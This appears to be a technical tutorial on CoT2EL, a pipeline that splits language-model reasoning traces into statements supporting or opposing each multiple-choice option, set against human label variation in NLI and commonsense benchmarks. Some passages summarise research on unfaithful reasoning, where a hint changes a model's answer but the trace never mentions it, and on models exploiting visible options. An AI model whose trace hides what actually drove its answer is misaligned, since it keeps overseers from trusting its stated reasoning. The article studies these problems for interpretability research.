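# Extracting Explanations for Each Answer Option from Language Model Reasoning Traces

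## Reasoning traces, answer options and human disagreement

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering. On a multiple-choice question, this text often discusses several of the listed answers and can contain good reasons for answers the model does not choose. Researchers can split the text into pieces and sort them by the answer each piece supports or opposes. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline for this, CoT2EL, to help explain why careful readers of the same question pick different answers, each with a sensible reason.

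### From a trace to a set of triples

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. In one question from Social IQa, a benchmark about everyday social situations, Ash failed a test, retook it and redeemed themselves. The question is whether Ash will feel (A) relieved, (B) accomplished or (C) proud. Each of these answers is an option. In classification tasks, where every item has the same fixed list of answers, researchers call an option a label.

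Chen and colleagues gave this question to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its trace links relief to the end of a worry, accomplishment to effort that paid off, and pride to self-esteem. Some back and forth between the three follows, and the model answers B. Splitting a few sentences of the trace by hand gives entries like these:

| Statement in the trace | Option | Stance |
|---|---|---|
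| "Passing the test might take away that anxiety." | A, relieved | support |
| "If Ash worked hard to retake and pass, then feeling accomplished makes sense." | B, accomplished | support |
| "Relieved is possible, but maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment." | A, relieved | oppose |
| (the same sentence) | B, accomplished | support |
| "Proud could also be there" | C, proud | support |

The stance records whether a statement supports or opposes the option beside it. The sentence about the primary feeling has two rows because it opposes one option by supporting another. A stricter reader might say that its opening words, taken alone, support A.

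Written out, the target is a set of triples:

E = {(eᵢ, lₓ, sᵢ) : eᵢ ∈ T, lₓ ∈ L, sᵢ ∈ {support, oppose}}

T is the trace and L is the list of options. Each eᵢ is an extracted statement, lₓ is the option it concerns, and sᵢ is its stance. The option-specific explanation of B consists of all statements in E labelled B, whether they support or oppose it. The definition does not require balance, so one option may have nine statements and another none, depending on what the model wrote.

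The condition eᵢ ∈ T matters most because it rules out reasons that the extracting program made up. CoT2EL enforces it by matching each statement to a discourse unit of the trace. A discourse unit is a clause-sized piece of text with one function in an argument, such as giving a reason or a contrast.

A directly generated explanation comes from naming an option in the prompt and asking a model to justify it. This is simpler than extracting explanations from a reasoning trace, but Chen and colleagues object that the model then starts from the answer and works back to a reason. A model told to defend an implausible option may invent a reason for it, and because it defends each option separately, it never has to compare them. In a reasoning trace, the model compares the options before it answers. Chen and colleagues use a judge model to test whether this makes the explanations in a trace better.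 The judge is a second language model that ranks or scores the options, with or without explanations in its prompt.

### Why the losing options need reasons too

People ranked Ash's possible feelings differently from DeepSeek R1. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) collected five ratings of each option on a scale from 1 to 5. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2, and "accomplished", the model's answer, only 3.6. The individual ratings for "accomplished" were 4, 2, 5, 2 and 5. The benchmark's official answer is not "proud" either. An explanation of the model's choice alone would therefore cover the option that people rated lowest and leave out any reasons they had for rating the other two higher.

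Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in the labels people give the same item. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the differing labels cannot all be right. Often they can, because the item may be ambiguous or more than one option may be correct. Differences caused by inattention count as errors instead. Most benchmarks remove both kinds of difference by taking a majority vote and storing one "gold" label.

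Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). An annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Each item is like a multiple-choice question with the same three options. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels per item for the ChaosNLI dataset, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. In one item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis says the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral, so an explanation of only one label would not account for half of the annotators' choices.

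Carelessness is unlikely to explain a split like that, because Nie and colleagues mixed in control items with a known, near-unanimous answer and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. Their items are not typical, though. They took only cases from the NLI benchmarks SNLI and MNLI where three of the original five annotators had chosen the majority label. The majority among a hundred people differed from the majority among five on 32% of the MNLI items, but these changed labels make up only about 5% of the whole development set from which they drew the items.

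Counting labels also hides differences between people who choose the same label. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked annotators to explain the labels they picked. In one item, the speaker in the premise complains about winter, when everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third chose neutral, since the same person might dislike the summer heat as well. Among 122 items, the team found 16 cases of such variation within a label. In an earlier version of the study, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), they reported that 83% of responses contained just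 one label, although annotators could choose several. Most of the variation in labels is therefore between people, each of whom has a fairly definite view.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. They had the same five annotators judge each hypothesis against a caption and then against the photograph that the caption described, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When the annotators split three to two on a caption, their mean confidence was still 4.67, compared with 5.39 when all five agreed. The researchers also compared 850 pairs of explanations, one for the caption and one for the photograph, on items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the same label but gave a different reason.

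Some evidence suggests that individual annotators are also consistent over time. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of four annotators had produced a label and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from the average of fifty, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of that signal is surely writing habit (one annotator writes longer explanations than the rest), so the result is stronger evidence that annotators are consistent than that their reasons are.

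### The human data

Chen and colleagues compare extracted reasons with human judgments on three datasets, which record those judgments in two quite different forms.

VariErr NLI contains 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, so each item already has ChaosNLI's hundred crowd labels and five older ones from MNLI. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four more annotators give each item one or more labels and write a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs anonymously, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, producing 7,732 judgments. A label counts as an error when none of the annotators who gave it still stands by their own explanation.

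In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered neutral because the premise gives only a lower bound. One answered contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars, but later rejected that reasoning. The contradiction label therefore counts as an error under the rule, although it would not have under a rule based on peer approval, since two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call their own definition strict. Applying it removed 129 of the 878 distinct item-label combinations. Items still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the variation remains even when annotators can withdraw their mistakes.

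The other two datasets come from Palta and colleagues, who drew 125 questions from Social IQa, with three options each, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a general-knowledge benchmark with five. Raters judged one option at a time on a scale from 1 to 5: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. Five people rated each option, and nobody rated two options of the same question. An option's plausibility score is the mean of its ratings. In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the option with the highest score was not the official answer. Many of those questions turned out to be ambiguous or to have options that fit the wording badly, so some of the human variation in these data reflects weak questions.

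Label counts and plausibility ratings measure different things. When a hundred annotators choose among three labels, the shares add up to one, so a larger share for neutral means a smaller share for at least one other label. Ratings have no such constraint, so all three of Ash's feelings can score above 3.5. The raters also never saw the options side by side, whereas much of a reasoning trace compares them. For example, "maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment" is about which feeling is primary, which the raters were not asked to judge.

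Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues prefer to compare rankings of options. They looked at 15 items that four different groups of annotators had labelled. Only 2.2% of the pairwise comparisons between groups gave identical label shares, while 43.3% gave the same order. Rankings were more stable than shares, but they still differed in more than half of the comparisons, and 15 items is a small sample.

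### Earlier explanations for individual options

The idea of giving a reason for each option predates reasoning models. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) trained three text generators, one per NLI label, and each generated an explanation supporting its own label for every item. Another model took the three explanations as input and scored the labels. Each option therefore had one supporting text and no separate text against it. They chose this design because, they argued, a system that writes a single explanation of the correct answer must already have worked out that answer, so the explanation is an afterthought even if it appears first. They also noticed that explanations of entailment tend to sound alike, so the scoring model could learn to recognise the type of explanation and ignore its content. To discourage this, they added training examples that paired an item with explanations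 of the right type from other items.

In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (ECQA, 2021), Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues had annotators write facts that justify the correct option and facts that refute each wrong one, for 10,962 questions. On average, a question has about two justifying facts and four refuting ones. However, the annotators knew the correct answer, and the answer key determined in advance which options they had to justify or refute. For example, one question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The correct answer in the key is "air", so the annotator had to refute "outside" and wrote that a frisbee can be outside even while not in play. This gives little reason to reject "outside". The format has no place for good reasons in favour of an option that the key marks wrong, and human label variation consists of such reasons.

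The winter-and-summer explanations come from LiveNLI, a dataset by Jiang and colleagues that contains 1,415 explanations, at least ten per item. Older collections often asked people to explain a label that somebody else had assigned. In LiveNLI, people explain the labels they chose themselves, a property the team calls ecological validity. VariErr NLI later adopted the same principle. The drawback is that a label nobody picks gets no explanation.

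Doctors' commentary on exam questions is closer to a reasoning trace because it discusses several options in turn in continuous prose. In *CasiMedicos-Arg*, Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues (2024) annotated explanations that volunteer doctors had written for 558 cases from Spain's medical residency exam, in four languages. They marked claims and premises and linked them with 2,431 support relations and 1,106 attack relations. One case concerns a three-year-old girl with early breast development. The doctor chooses regular follow-up and rejects the other options: paediatricians use ultrasound rather than mammography, a biopsy requires warning signs, and the hormone treatment is for a condition that the tests do not suggest. Attack relations include remarks that a finding is irrelevant as well as contradictions. Because the relations link claims and premises to one another, a premise may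 be connected to an option only through a claim, whereas CoT2EL's triples link every statement directly to an option.

Larger language models made explanations easier to write. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) prompted models to list every explanation they could find for each NLI label. The models generated these explanations directly, and each one supported its label. When a few human labels guided the selection, the explanations worked about as well as human-written ones for estimating how a crowd would split across the labels. The next step was to extract explanations from reasoning traces, partly to avoid needing those human labels.

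### Two meanings of "faithful"

Kumar and Talukdar called an explanation faithful if it tracks how the model reaches its decision. Chen and colleagues use the word differently in the CoT2EL study, where their list of extraction errors counts a statement as unfaithful if it rewrites the trace or adds to it.

An extracted statement is faithful to the trace if it matches the trace in content, option and stance, which anyone can check by comparing the two. Faithfulness to the model's computation means that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer, and this can't be checked by reading the trace. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use faithfulness in this second sense and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful, and they suggest that this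 may be the worst case.

Suppose someone adds a line to the Ash question saying that a teacher thinks the answer is C, and the model changes its answer from B to C. Its trace is almost the same as before. It still contains the remark that pride has to do with satisfaction in one's own achievements, and it never mentions the teacher. An extraction program stores that remark as support for C. The triple is faithful to the trace, but it is wrong as an account of the model's computation, because the teacher's opinion changed the answer. The remark can't have changed it, since it was also in the earlier trace, when the model answered B.

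The example is invented, but *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same pattern as a representative failure, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays nearly unchanged and never acknowledges the hint. Traces often do acknowledge hints, however. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword count in which 87.5% of traces acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that users see. This supports extracting reasons from the trace rather than the answer, although a keyword shows only that the hint was mentioned.

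*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a trace can fall short: it may contain reasoning that the model did not use, or leave out something that was causally important. Better extraction fixes neither problem. A program that copies only what is in the trace cannot recover what was left out, so the extracted triples do not reveal the omission. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes that most existing tests judge a model or a whole response. An extracted statement is a single step, and a trace that passes as a whole may still contain steps that made no difference to the answer.

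## Getting a reasoning trace that discusses every option

The first practical choice is whether to extract the reasons for each option from a trace or generate them directly. Chen and colleagues did both on the same questions, using short prompts that are easy to reuse.

### The two prompts

To get a trace for a Social IQa question, Chen and colleagues give the model the scenario, the question and the lettered options. They tell it to choose the most appropriate option and to start its answer with a single letter. The NLI prompt works the same way, with entailment, neutral and contradiction as the options. They don't ask for reasons in either prompt. The reasons appear because models such as DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B, the two they used, write at length before they answer. A model without a separate trace would presumably give the letter first, so any reasons it added would defend an answer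 it had already given.

Direct generation takes one prompt per option, so the question about Ash needs three. Each prompt describes the model as an expert in social intelligence questions and requests all possible explanations of why the most appropriate answer is "relieved" (or "accomplished", or "proud"), without introductory phrases. The prompts for Social IQa and CommonsenseQA don't list the other options, so the model explains "relieved" without being given "proud" as an alternative. Part of the isolation that Chen and colleagues object to therefore comes from their own prompts, and listing the other options would reduce it.

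The main advantage of direct generation is that it covers every option, since each gets its own prompt. It also works with models that have no visible trace, and nobody has to split up a long text afterwards. The drawback is that it produces too many reasons, so somebody has to select from them. In their earlier study, *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen and colleagues had an annotator check 1,581 generated explanations for 100 NLI items, or almost sixteen per item. Whether they took the first explanations or the longest ones made little difference, but the number taken per label mattered. With one explanation for each of the three labels, Llama 3 estimated the crowd's label shares less accurately than with no explanations, probably because equal numbers suggest that the labels are equally likely. When a few human labels determined how many explanations to take for each label, Llama 3 did better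 than with none. GPT-4o improved in both cases.

Surprisingly, the explanations the annotator rejected were, on most measures, slightly more useful for estimating the crowd's labels than those the annotator accepted. The researchers suspect that the rejected explanations were more varied, and they point out that this was one person's judgment. Still, a generated reason can evidently improve a model's estimate without being a good reason, so the concern about invented reasons remains.

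In a trace, the model can instead compare options. In the Ash example, R1 considers whether "proud" or "accomplished" fits better. A model that sees only one option can't do this. Traces also gave better agreement with human rankings in Chen and colleagues' tests, which a later section examines. But the prompt doesn't require the model to discuss every option.

### Traces also start from the options

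Chen and colleagues call a trace "forward" reasoning because the model writes it before the answer. But the model already has the options when it writes the trace, so it can still start from one of them and produce reasons to pick it.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports this behaviour on HiToM, a benchmark about what the characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. When reasoning models could see the options, they often stopped working through the story step by step and looked for superficial justifications of the candidates. Removing the options substantially improved their accuracy, but lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 0.557 to 0.510. On questions like these, a trace contains some of the same backward justification that Chen and colleagues dislike in direct generation.

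The effect isn't limited to one benchmark. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied whether the models saw the options before reasoning, after reasoning or not at all. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-text performance as long as the models did all their reasoning before the options appeared. Large models that reasoned with the options in view tended to score significantly higher than they did in free text. The researchers measure the excess as

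E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is accuracy when the model sees the k options, and A_FT is accuracy when it doesn't. If a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, and 60% of the same questions in free text, then E = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. This means that for about ten of every hundred questions, the model's correct answer depends on seeing the options. Adding an option saying that none of the others is correct reduced the effect.

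Hiding the options might therefore give cleaner reasoning, but it doesn't help with extraction, because a model that wasn't shown "relieved" and "proud" is unlikely to discuss either.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) removed the question and kept the options. They ran 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.557 on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 0.25. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, and in 15 of 36 when it was missing.

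To see how the models managed this, the researchers read 180 of the ARC traces written without the question. The models recalled facts about the options, discarded false ones, looked for patterns in the list and tried to guess the missing question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model guessed that the question was about renewable resources and chose trees. When the models guessed at the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the traces that ended in a correct answer and 9% of those that ended in a wrong one. In a few traces, the models used much cruder reasoning, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

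An extraction program could store "the other three are non-renewable" as support for trees. That would be faithful to the trace, but the reason depends on the other options. Palta and colleagues' raters saw one option at a time, so they could not have used this reason.

Models differ a lot in how much they can infer from the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on the options of 400 legal questions that had passed an earlier screening. DeepSeek R1 wrote an average of 1,363 tokens per item and scored 0.231, which is chance level, while GPT-5.6, which also reasons, scored 0.524. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.343 with or without extended thinking. A long trace therefore doesn't show that a model is exploiting the options. R1's low score is also mildly reassuring about the work of Chen and colleagues, who relied on R1, although legal questions are very different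 from Social IQa.

### How models reject options

Balepur and colleagues also read traces for the same questions with the question text restored. The models still eliminated options and used shallow cues, but they usually used the cues as a sanity check after solving the problem. For a question about the speed of a turtle, one model wrote that some of the listed speeds were implausibly fast. That remark is a good argument against those options, but the model may have written it too late to affect its choice.

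Rejections also tend to be less informative than endorsements. Chen and colleagues found that in many traces, the model rejects one label vaguely and supports another explicitly. In the Ash trace, for example, the model rejects "relieved" without saying what is wrong with it.

Asking the model which options are wrong, as a way to get better rejections, can change which questions it answers correctly, even though the task is in principle the same as asking which option is right. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, using general-knowledge and Chinese medical questions. On the general-knowledge set, Qwen's accuracy was 65.5% when picking the correct option and 65.4% when picking out the incorrect ones. Of the questions it got right under at least one version, it got 75% right under both. This overlap ranged from 73%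 to 79% across the models and datasets. Qwen got about 18% of all the general-knowledge questions right under one version and wrong under the other.

The two versions also produced distinguishable internal states in the models' middle layers, and swapping those states between the versions changed some of the answers. So reasons collected with an elimination prompt may explain a somewhat different decision from the one that needs explaining. Gao and colleagues tested small models without long traces, and note that earlier studies disagree on whether elimination prompts raise or lower accuracy.

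### Prior belief and the reasons a model gives

A model often favours one option before it writes anything. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) studies how this preference affects the trace. In psychology, confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. The paper tests three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B) on five multiple-choice benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA and Social IQa.

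As a stand-in for the model's belief, they used the probability P(Aᵢ|Q) that it gives each option Aᵢ when it answers question Q directly, with no reasoning. The strength of the belief is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −(1/log n) × Σ P(Aᵢ|Q) log P(Aᵢ|Q)

where n is the number of options. Low entropy means a strong belief. With three options at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, H is about 0.36, and at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 it is about 0.98.

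They then treated reasoning as two stages, in which the model writes a rationale R and uses it to choose an answer A:

P(A, R|Q) = P(R|Q) × P(A|Q, R)

In the first stage, they sampled ten traces per question and scored each on several features. One score, computed with a separate entailment model, measures how far the steps explain why the other options are wrong. They also had four larger models vote on which answer each trace supported.

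The detailed results are mostly for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model's initial belief was strong, its traces were shorter, focused on the answer they supported, and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. They were also more likely to support the answer the model initially favoured. When the belief was weak, the traces explicitly ruled out options more often.

The second stage showed a similar pull. Wan and colleagues gave one model a trace written by another, using only cases where the trace supported an answer different from the reader's own first choice. They counted how often the reader followed the trace:

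| Benchmark | Trace written by | Read by | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social IQa | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social IQa | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Models often state a conclusion partway through a trace, and this early commitment also matters. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B's final answer matched the one its trace supported 96% of the time when the trace contained such a conclusion and no explicit rejections. The match rate was 82% for traces with neither and 78% for traces with explicit rejections but no conclusion, so rejecting options was not linked to higher agreement in the way that stating a conclusion was.

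"Confirmation bias" may be too strong a name for some of this. An easy question produces a confident first answer and also leaves less to discuss, so a short trace could be appropriate. The correlations are also between averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which hides much of the variation between individual questions. Wan and colleagues tested small models prompted to reason once, and say they did not study models that switch between lines of thought, as R1 does in the Ash trace.

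If this pattern holds for larger reasoning models, their traces will cover the options the model doesn't choose least when the model is confident. The model will be confident on some questions where people disagree, and a study of human label variation needs the reasons that those traces leave out.

### Asking for one answer or for every option

An obvious remedy is to change the prompt. In the Ash example, the prompt could tell the model to give reasons for and against "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" before choosing. Unlike the direct-generation prompts, this prompt includes all the options, so the model can still compare them.

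However, asking the model to weigh every option changes what its statements explain. Under Chen and colleagues' prompt, the model discusses whatever comes up as it works toward one answer. If it writes six statements about "accomplished" and one about "proud", the imbalance is some evidence of how it approached the question. Under the prompt to weigh everything, the model writes a paragraph about "proud" because it was told to. The resulting survey of what can be said about each option may be just what someone studying human disagreement wants, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would have answered the ordinary question.

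The answer may also change, as it did for many questions in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so it is worth running both prompts and comparing the answers. If the model picks B under the first prompt and C under the second, reasons from the second trace should not go into an explanation of why it picked B.

Some models may not discuss every option in the trace even when instructed to. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that instructions generally don't change the reasoning style of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and that the researchers could adjust only its reasoning effort. Such a model might discuss the options in its visible answer while its trace stays much the same. Reasons against an option may be especially hard to elicit. The same study trained Qwen3-235B to acknowledge hints that had influenced its answer. On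 a 100-point measure of how well a monitor could detect that influence from the trace, the score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one.

### Raw traces and provider summaries

All of this requires access to the trace. Open-weight models such as R1 and QwQ return the full text. For some of their reasoning models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have returned a summary instead.

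A summary rewrites the trace in fewer words, and it is likely to cut the most about the options the model rejected. An invented summary of the Ash trace might read, "The model considered relief and pride but settled on accomplishment because Ash had worked for the result." This still gives a reason for "accomplished", but it omits the point that passing might take away Ash's anxiety, along with everything specific about pride. An extraction program would find almost nothing for those two options, although the full trace covers both.

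Statements copied from a summary would fail the condition eᵢ ∈ T, because T is the trace itself. Checking the statements against the summary would not reveal this, since they would match it perfectly. Anyone working from summaries should label the statements as taken from a summary, and should not treat an option's absence from a summary as evidence that the model ignored it.

### Checking coverage

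After extraction, a simple count shows where the gaps are. The five entries taken from the Ash trace in the previous section give this:

| Option | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| A, relieved | 1 | 1 |
| B, accomplished | 2 | 0 |
| C, proud | 1 | 0 |

Every option has at least one statement, so coverage is complete by the loosest standard. But the only statement for C, "Proud could also be there", is barely a reason, so someone should read the statements as well as count them. When a row is empty, searching the trace for the option's name or letter can help show why. The extraction program may have missed the model's discussion of the option, or the option may appear only where the model repeats the list at the start, as Ash does in R1's trace.

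Extracted statements can score well against human annotation even when the trace skips some options. Chen and colleagues compare each option's supporting and opposing statements with an annotator's separately, and a pair of empty sets scores a perfect 1. If a trace discusses only two of the five options in a CommonsenseQA question, and the program and the annotator both find nothing for the other three, six of the ten comparisons score 1 and the average is at least 0.6. This is reasonable for testing extraction, since there was nothing to extract for those three options, but coverage has to be measured separately.

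Sampling more traces should fill some of the gaps. If an option is discussed in a fraction p of a model's traces, the chance that it is absent from all of m independent traces is (1 − p)ᵐ. For ten traces, that chance is about 3% when p = 0.3 and about 82% when p = 0.02. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that questions the model is confident about may be closer to the second case, since a strong belief would affect every sample in the same direction. For those questions, traces from a different model may help more than further samples from the same one, because models differ in which questions they are confident about.

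Pooled traces can end in different answers, so each statement should have a label naming the trace and model it came from. If an option still has no explanation after pooling, a directly generated one can fill the row, as long as its label shows that it did not come from a trace.

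## Splitting the trace and assigning each piece to an option

CoT2EL uses two stages to turn a trace's continuous prose into the separate triples defined earlier, each with an option and a stance. First, language models pick out the relevant sentences and sort them. Then two discourse segmenters, which are programs that cut text into discourse units, help restore the trace's original wording.

### The four steps of CoT2EL

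The pipeline takes a question Q, its options L and the trace T that the reasoning model wrote for them. In the first step, the reasoning model receives T with an instruction to list separately "all the original sentences" that support and oppose each option.

The layout of these lists varies a lot. In the second step, Chen and colleagues therefore have the corresponding base model (DeepSeek V3 for R1, Qwen 2.5 Max for QwQ) convert the list to JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. Each option gets a "support" list and an "oppose" list, and either can be empty. For Ash's first option, the result might look like this:

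```
"A. relieved": {
  "support": ["Passing the test might take away that anxiety."],
  "oppose":  ["Relieved is possible, but maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment."]
}
```

Another check makes sure each option letter is paired with the right label. The JSON now contains a set called EL, which is a first version of the triples (eᵢ, lₓ, sᵢ) defined earlier.

At this point, nothing guarantees that every statement comes from the trace (eᵢ ∈ T). Models sometimes reword sentences even when prompted, as here, to copy the originals.

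The third step goes back to the original trace. Two segmenters each cut it into discourse units, and the program pools the results:

U = DSeg₁(T) ∪ DSeg₂(T)

In the fourth step, the program replaces every extracted statement with the most similar unit in U:

EL_filter = {(eᵢ*, lₓ, sᵢ) : eᵢ* = argmax Sim(u, eᵢ) over all u ∈ U}

The similarity measure is SequenceMatcher, a standard tool in the Python programming language. It finds stretches of characters that two strings share and computes

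Sim(u, e) = 2M / (|u| + |e|)

where M is the number of matching characters and |u| and |e| are the lengths of the strings. Suppose the model had changed the sentence about anxiety to "Passing the test could remove that anxiety." That string has 43 characters, the original has 46, and 33 of them match, so the similarity is 66/89, or about 0.74. No other unit in the trace is nearly as close, so the original wording replaces the paraphrase.

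This step changes only the text. It keeps the option and stance from the JSON, so a statement the model assigned to the wrong option stays under that option.

### Why the prompt asks for both sides

In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues found that when they asked the reasoning model only for reasons in favour of each option, it tended to mix in opposing statements. Asking for both supporting and opposing statements, separately, reduced the mixing significantly, although they give no figures.

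They don't test why this works, but a plausible explanation is that some sentences are relevant to an option without favoring it. For "relieved", one example is "Relieved is possible, but maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment". If the model can only list supporting sentences, it must either include this one or leave out something relevant. If it also has a list for opposing sentences, it can put the sentence there. It therefore makes sense to request both lists even when only one is needed, and to discard the other.

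### What the two segmenters do

One segmenter follows Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which divides text into units of roughly one clause and then links them by relations such as cause or condition. CoT2EL uses only the division into units.

*Two-pass Discourse Segmentation with Pairing and Global Features* (2014) treats finding the units as a labelling task. A program labels each word B if it begins a new unit and C if it continues the current one. In "If Ash worked hard to retake and pass, then feeling accomplished makes sense," the word "then" should get a B, which separates the condition from the conclusion. A segmenter might also put a B on "to", because "to retake and pass" is a purpose clause.

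The other segmenter follows the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of texts in which annotators marked connectives, words such as "because" and "however" that show how one idea relates to another. The segmenter detects connectives and uses them to identify the clauses they introduce. The Ash trace contains many, including "since", "so", "but" and "whereas". The "but" in "not just relief but also a sense of achievement" doesn't count, because it joins two noun phrases, not clauses.

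The two methods complement each other. The clause segmenter can find a boundary that no connective marks, as in "Ash didn't just pass a test; they redeemed themselves." The connective detector has a narrower job and does it more accurately. Chen and colleagues trained both with DisCoDisCo, a system that won a 2021 competition in discourse segmentation. For clause units they used GUM, an English corpus with many genres, and for connectives they used version 3 of the PDTB. On test data from the same corpora, averaged over five runs, the scores were:

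| Segmenter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause units (RST) | 84.1 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| Connectives (PDTB) | 94.2 | 95.3 | 94.7 |

Precision is the share of the program's detections that are right, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and F1 combines the two. About one in six of the clause boundaries it marks is wrong, and it misses about one in five of the real ones. When it misses a boundary, two clauses that may concern different options stay joined in one unit.

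These scores don't measure how well the segmenters handle reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues used the segmenters' output without testing them comprehensively on traces. They list this as a limitation because traces are often informal and fragmented, and they suggest training segmenters on annotated traces instead.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, go further and argue that existing discourse schemes fit traces poorly. Traces often contain self-checking, which is rare in news articles. Organised texts also often contain passages that depend on something later, whereas a model writes each step using only what came before. Both points concern the relations between units more than the boundaries between them, so they matter less for CoT2EL, which uses only the boundaries.

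### How finely to cut a trace

According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of studies on reasoning traces use a much simpler method, starting a new step at every blank line. This fails when a model uses few line breaks. A language model could split the trace instead, but the paper warns that it may alter the text and may split the same trace differently on another run. *Reasoning Jury* splits at a blank line only when it follows the end of a sentence.

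Paragraphs are often coherent enough for studying types of reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that 82.2% of paragraph-level segments contained exactly one type of mental process. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the share of segments with exactly one type from 73.2% to 89.0%, but increased the average number of segments per trace from 112 to 182.

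Paragraphs are too coarse for option-specific explanations. The longest paragraph in the Ash trace, as Chen and colleagues print it, begins with the meaning of "proud" and then weighs all three feelings. Even a single sentence can support one option in its first half and another in its second.

Two further studies tested splitters on traces directly. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a program that splits traces at words a particular model typically uses for transitions. On 545 traces for difficult science questions, 91.5% of its segments matched a split by GPT-5 Mini, and nearly all the others contained more than one step. This result doesn't show how well the program agrees with people. *SafeRBench* (2025) used 200 traces that three experts had segmented. GPT-4o was the most consistent with the experts,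 and the open-weight Qwen-2.5-72B scored above 0.8 on boundary F1. These results aren't comparable with the clause segmenter's 82.3 because the two tests used different units.

### The Ash trace, unit by unit

The earlier table of triples used only a few sentences of R1's trace. Cutting the whole trace by hand into clause-sized units and assigning each one to an option gives a fuller table. It shows only part of some long units.

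| Unit | A, relieved | B, accomplished | C, proud |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… a release from the stress or worry about having failed before" | support | | |
| "Passing the test might take away that anxiety." | support | | |
| "'Accomplished'(B) implies a sense of achievement" | | support | |
| "… would make them feel like they've accomplished something" | | support | |
| "'Proud' (C) is more about self-esteem or satisfaction in one's own achievements." | | | support |
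| "so passing now would alleviate that" | support | | |
| "But redemption often involves not just relief but also a sense of achievement." | support | support | |
| "So both A and B are possible." | support | support | |
| "then feeling accomplished makes sense" | | support | |
| "Relieved is possible" | support | | |
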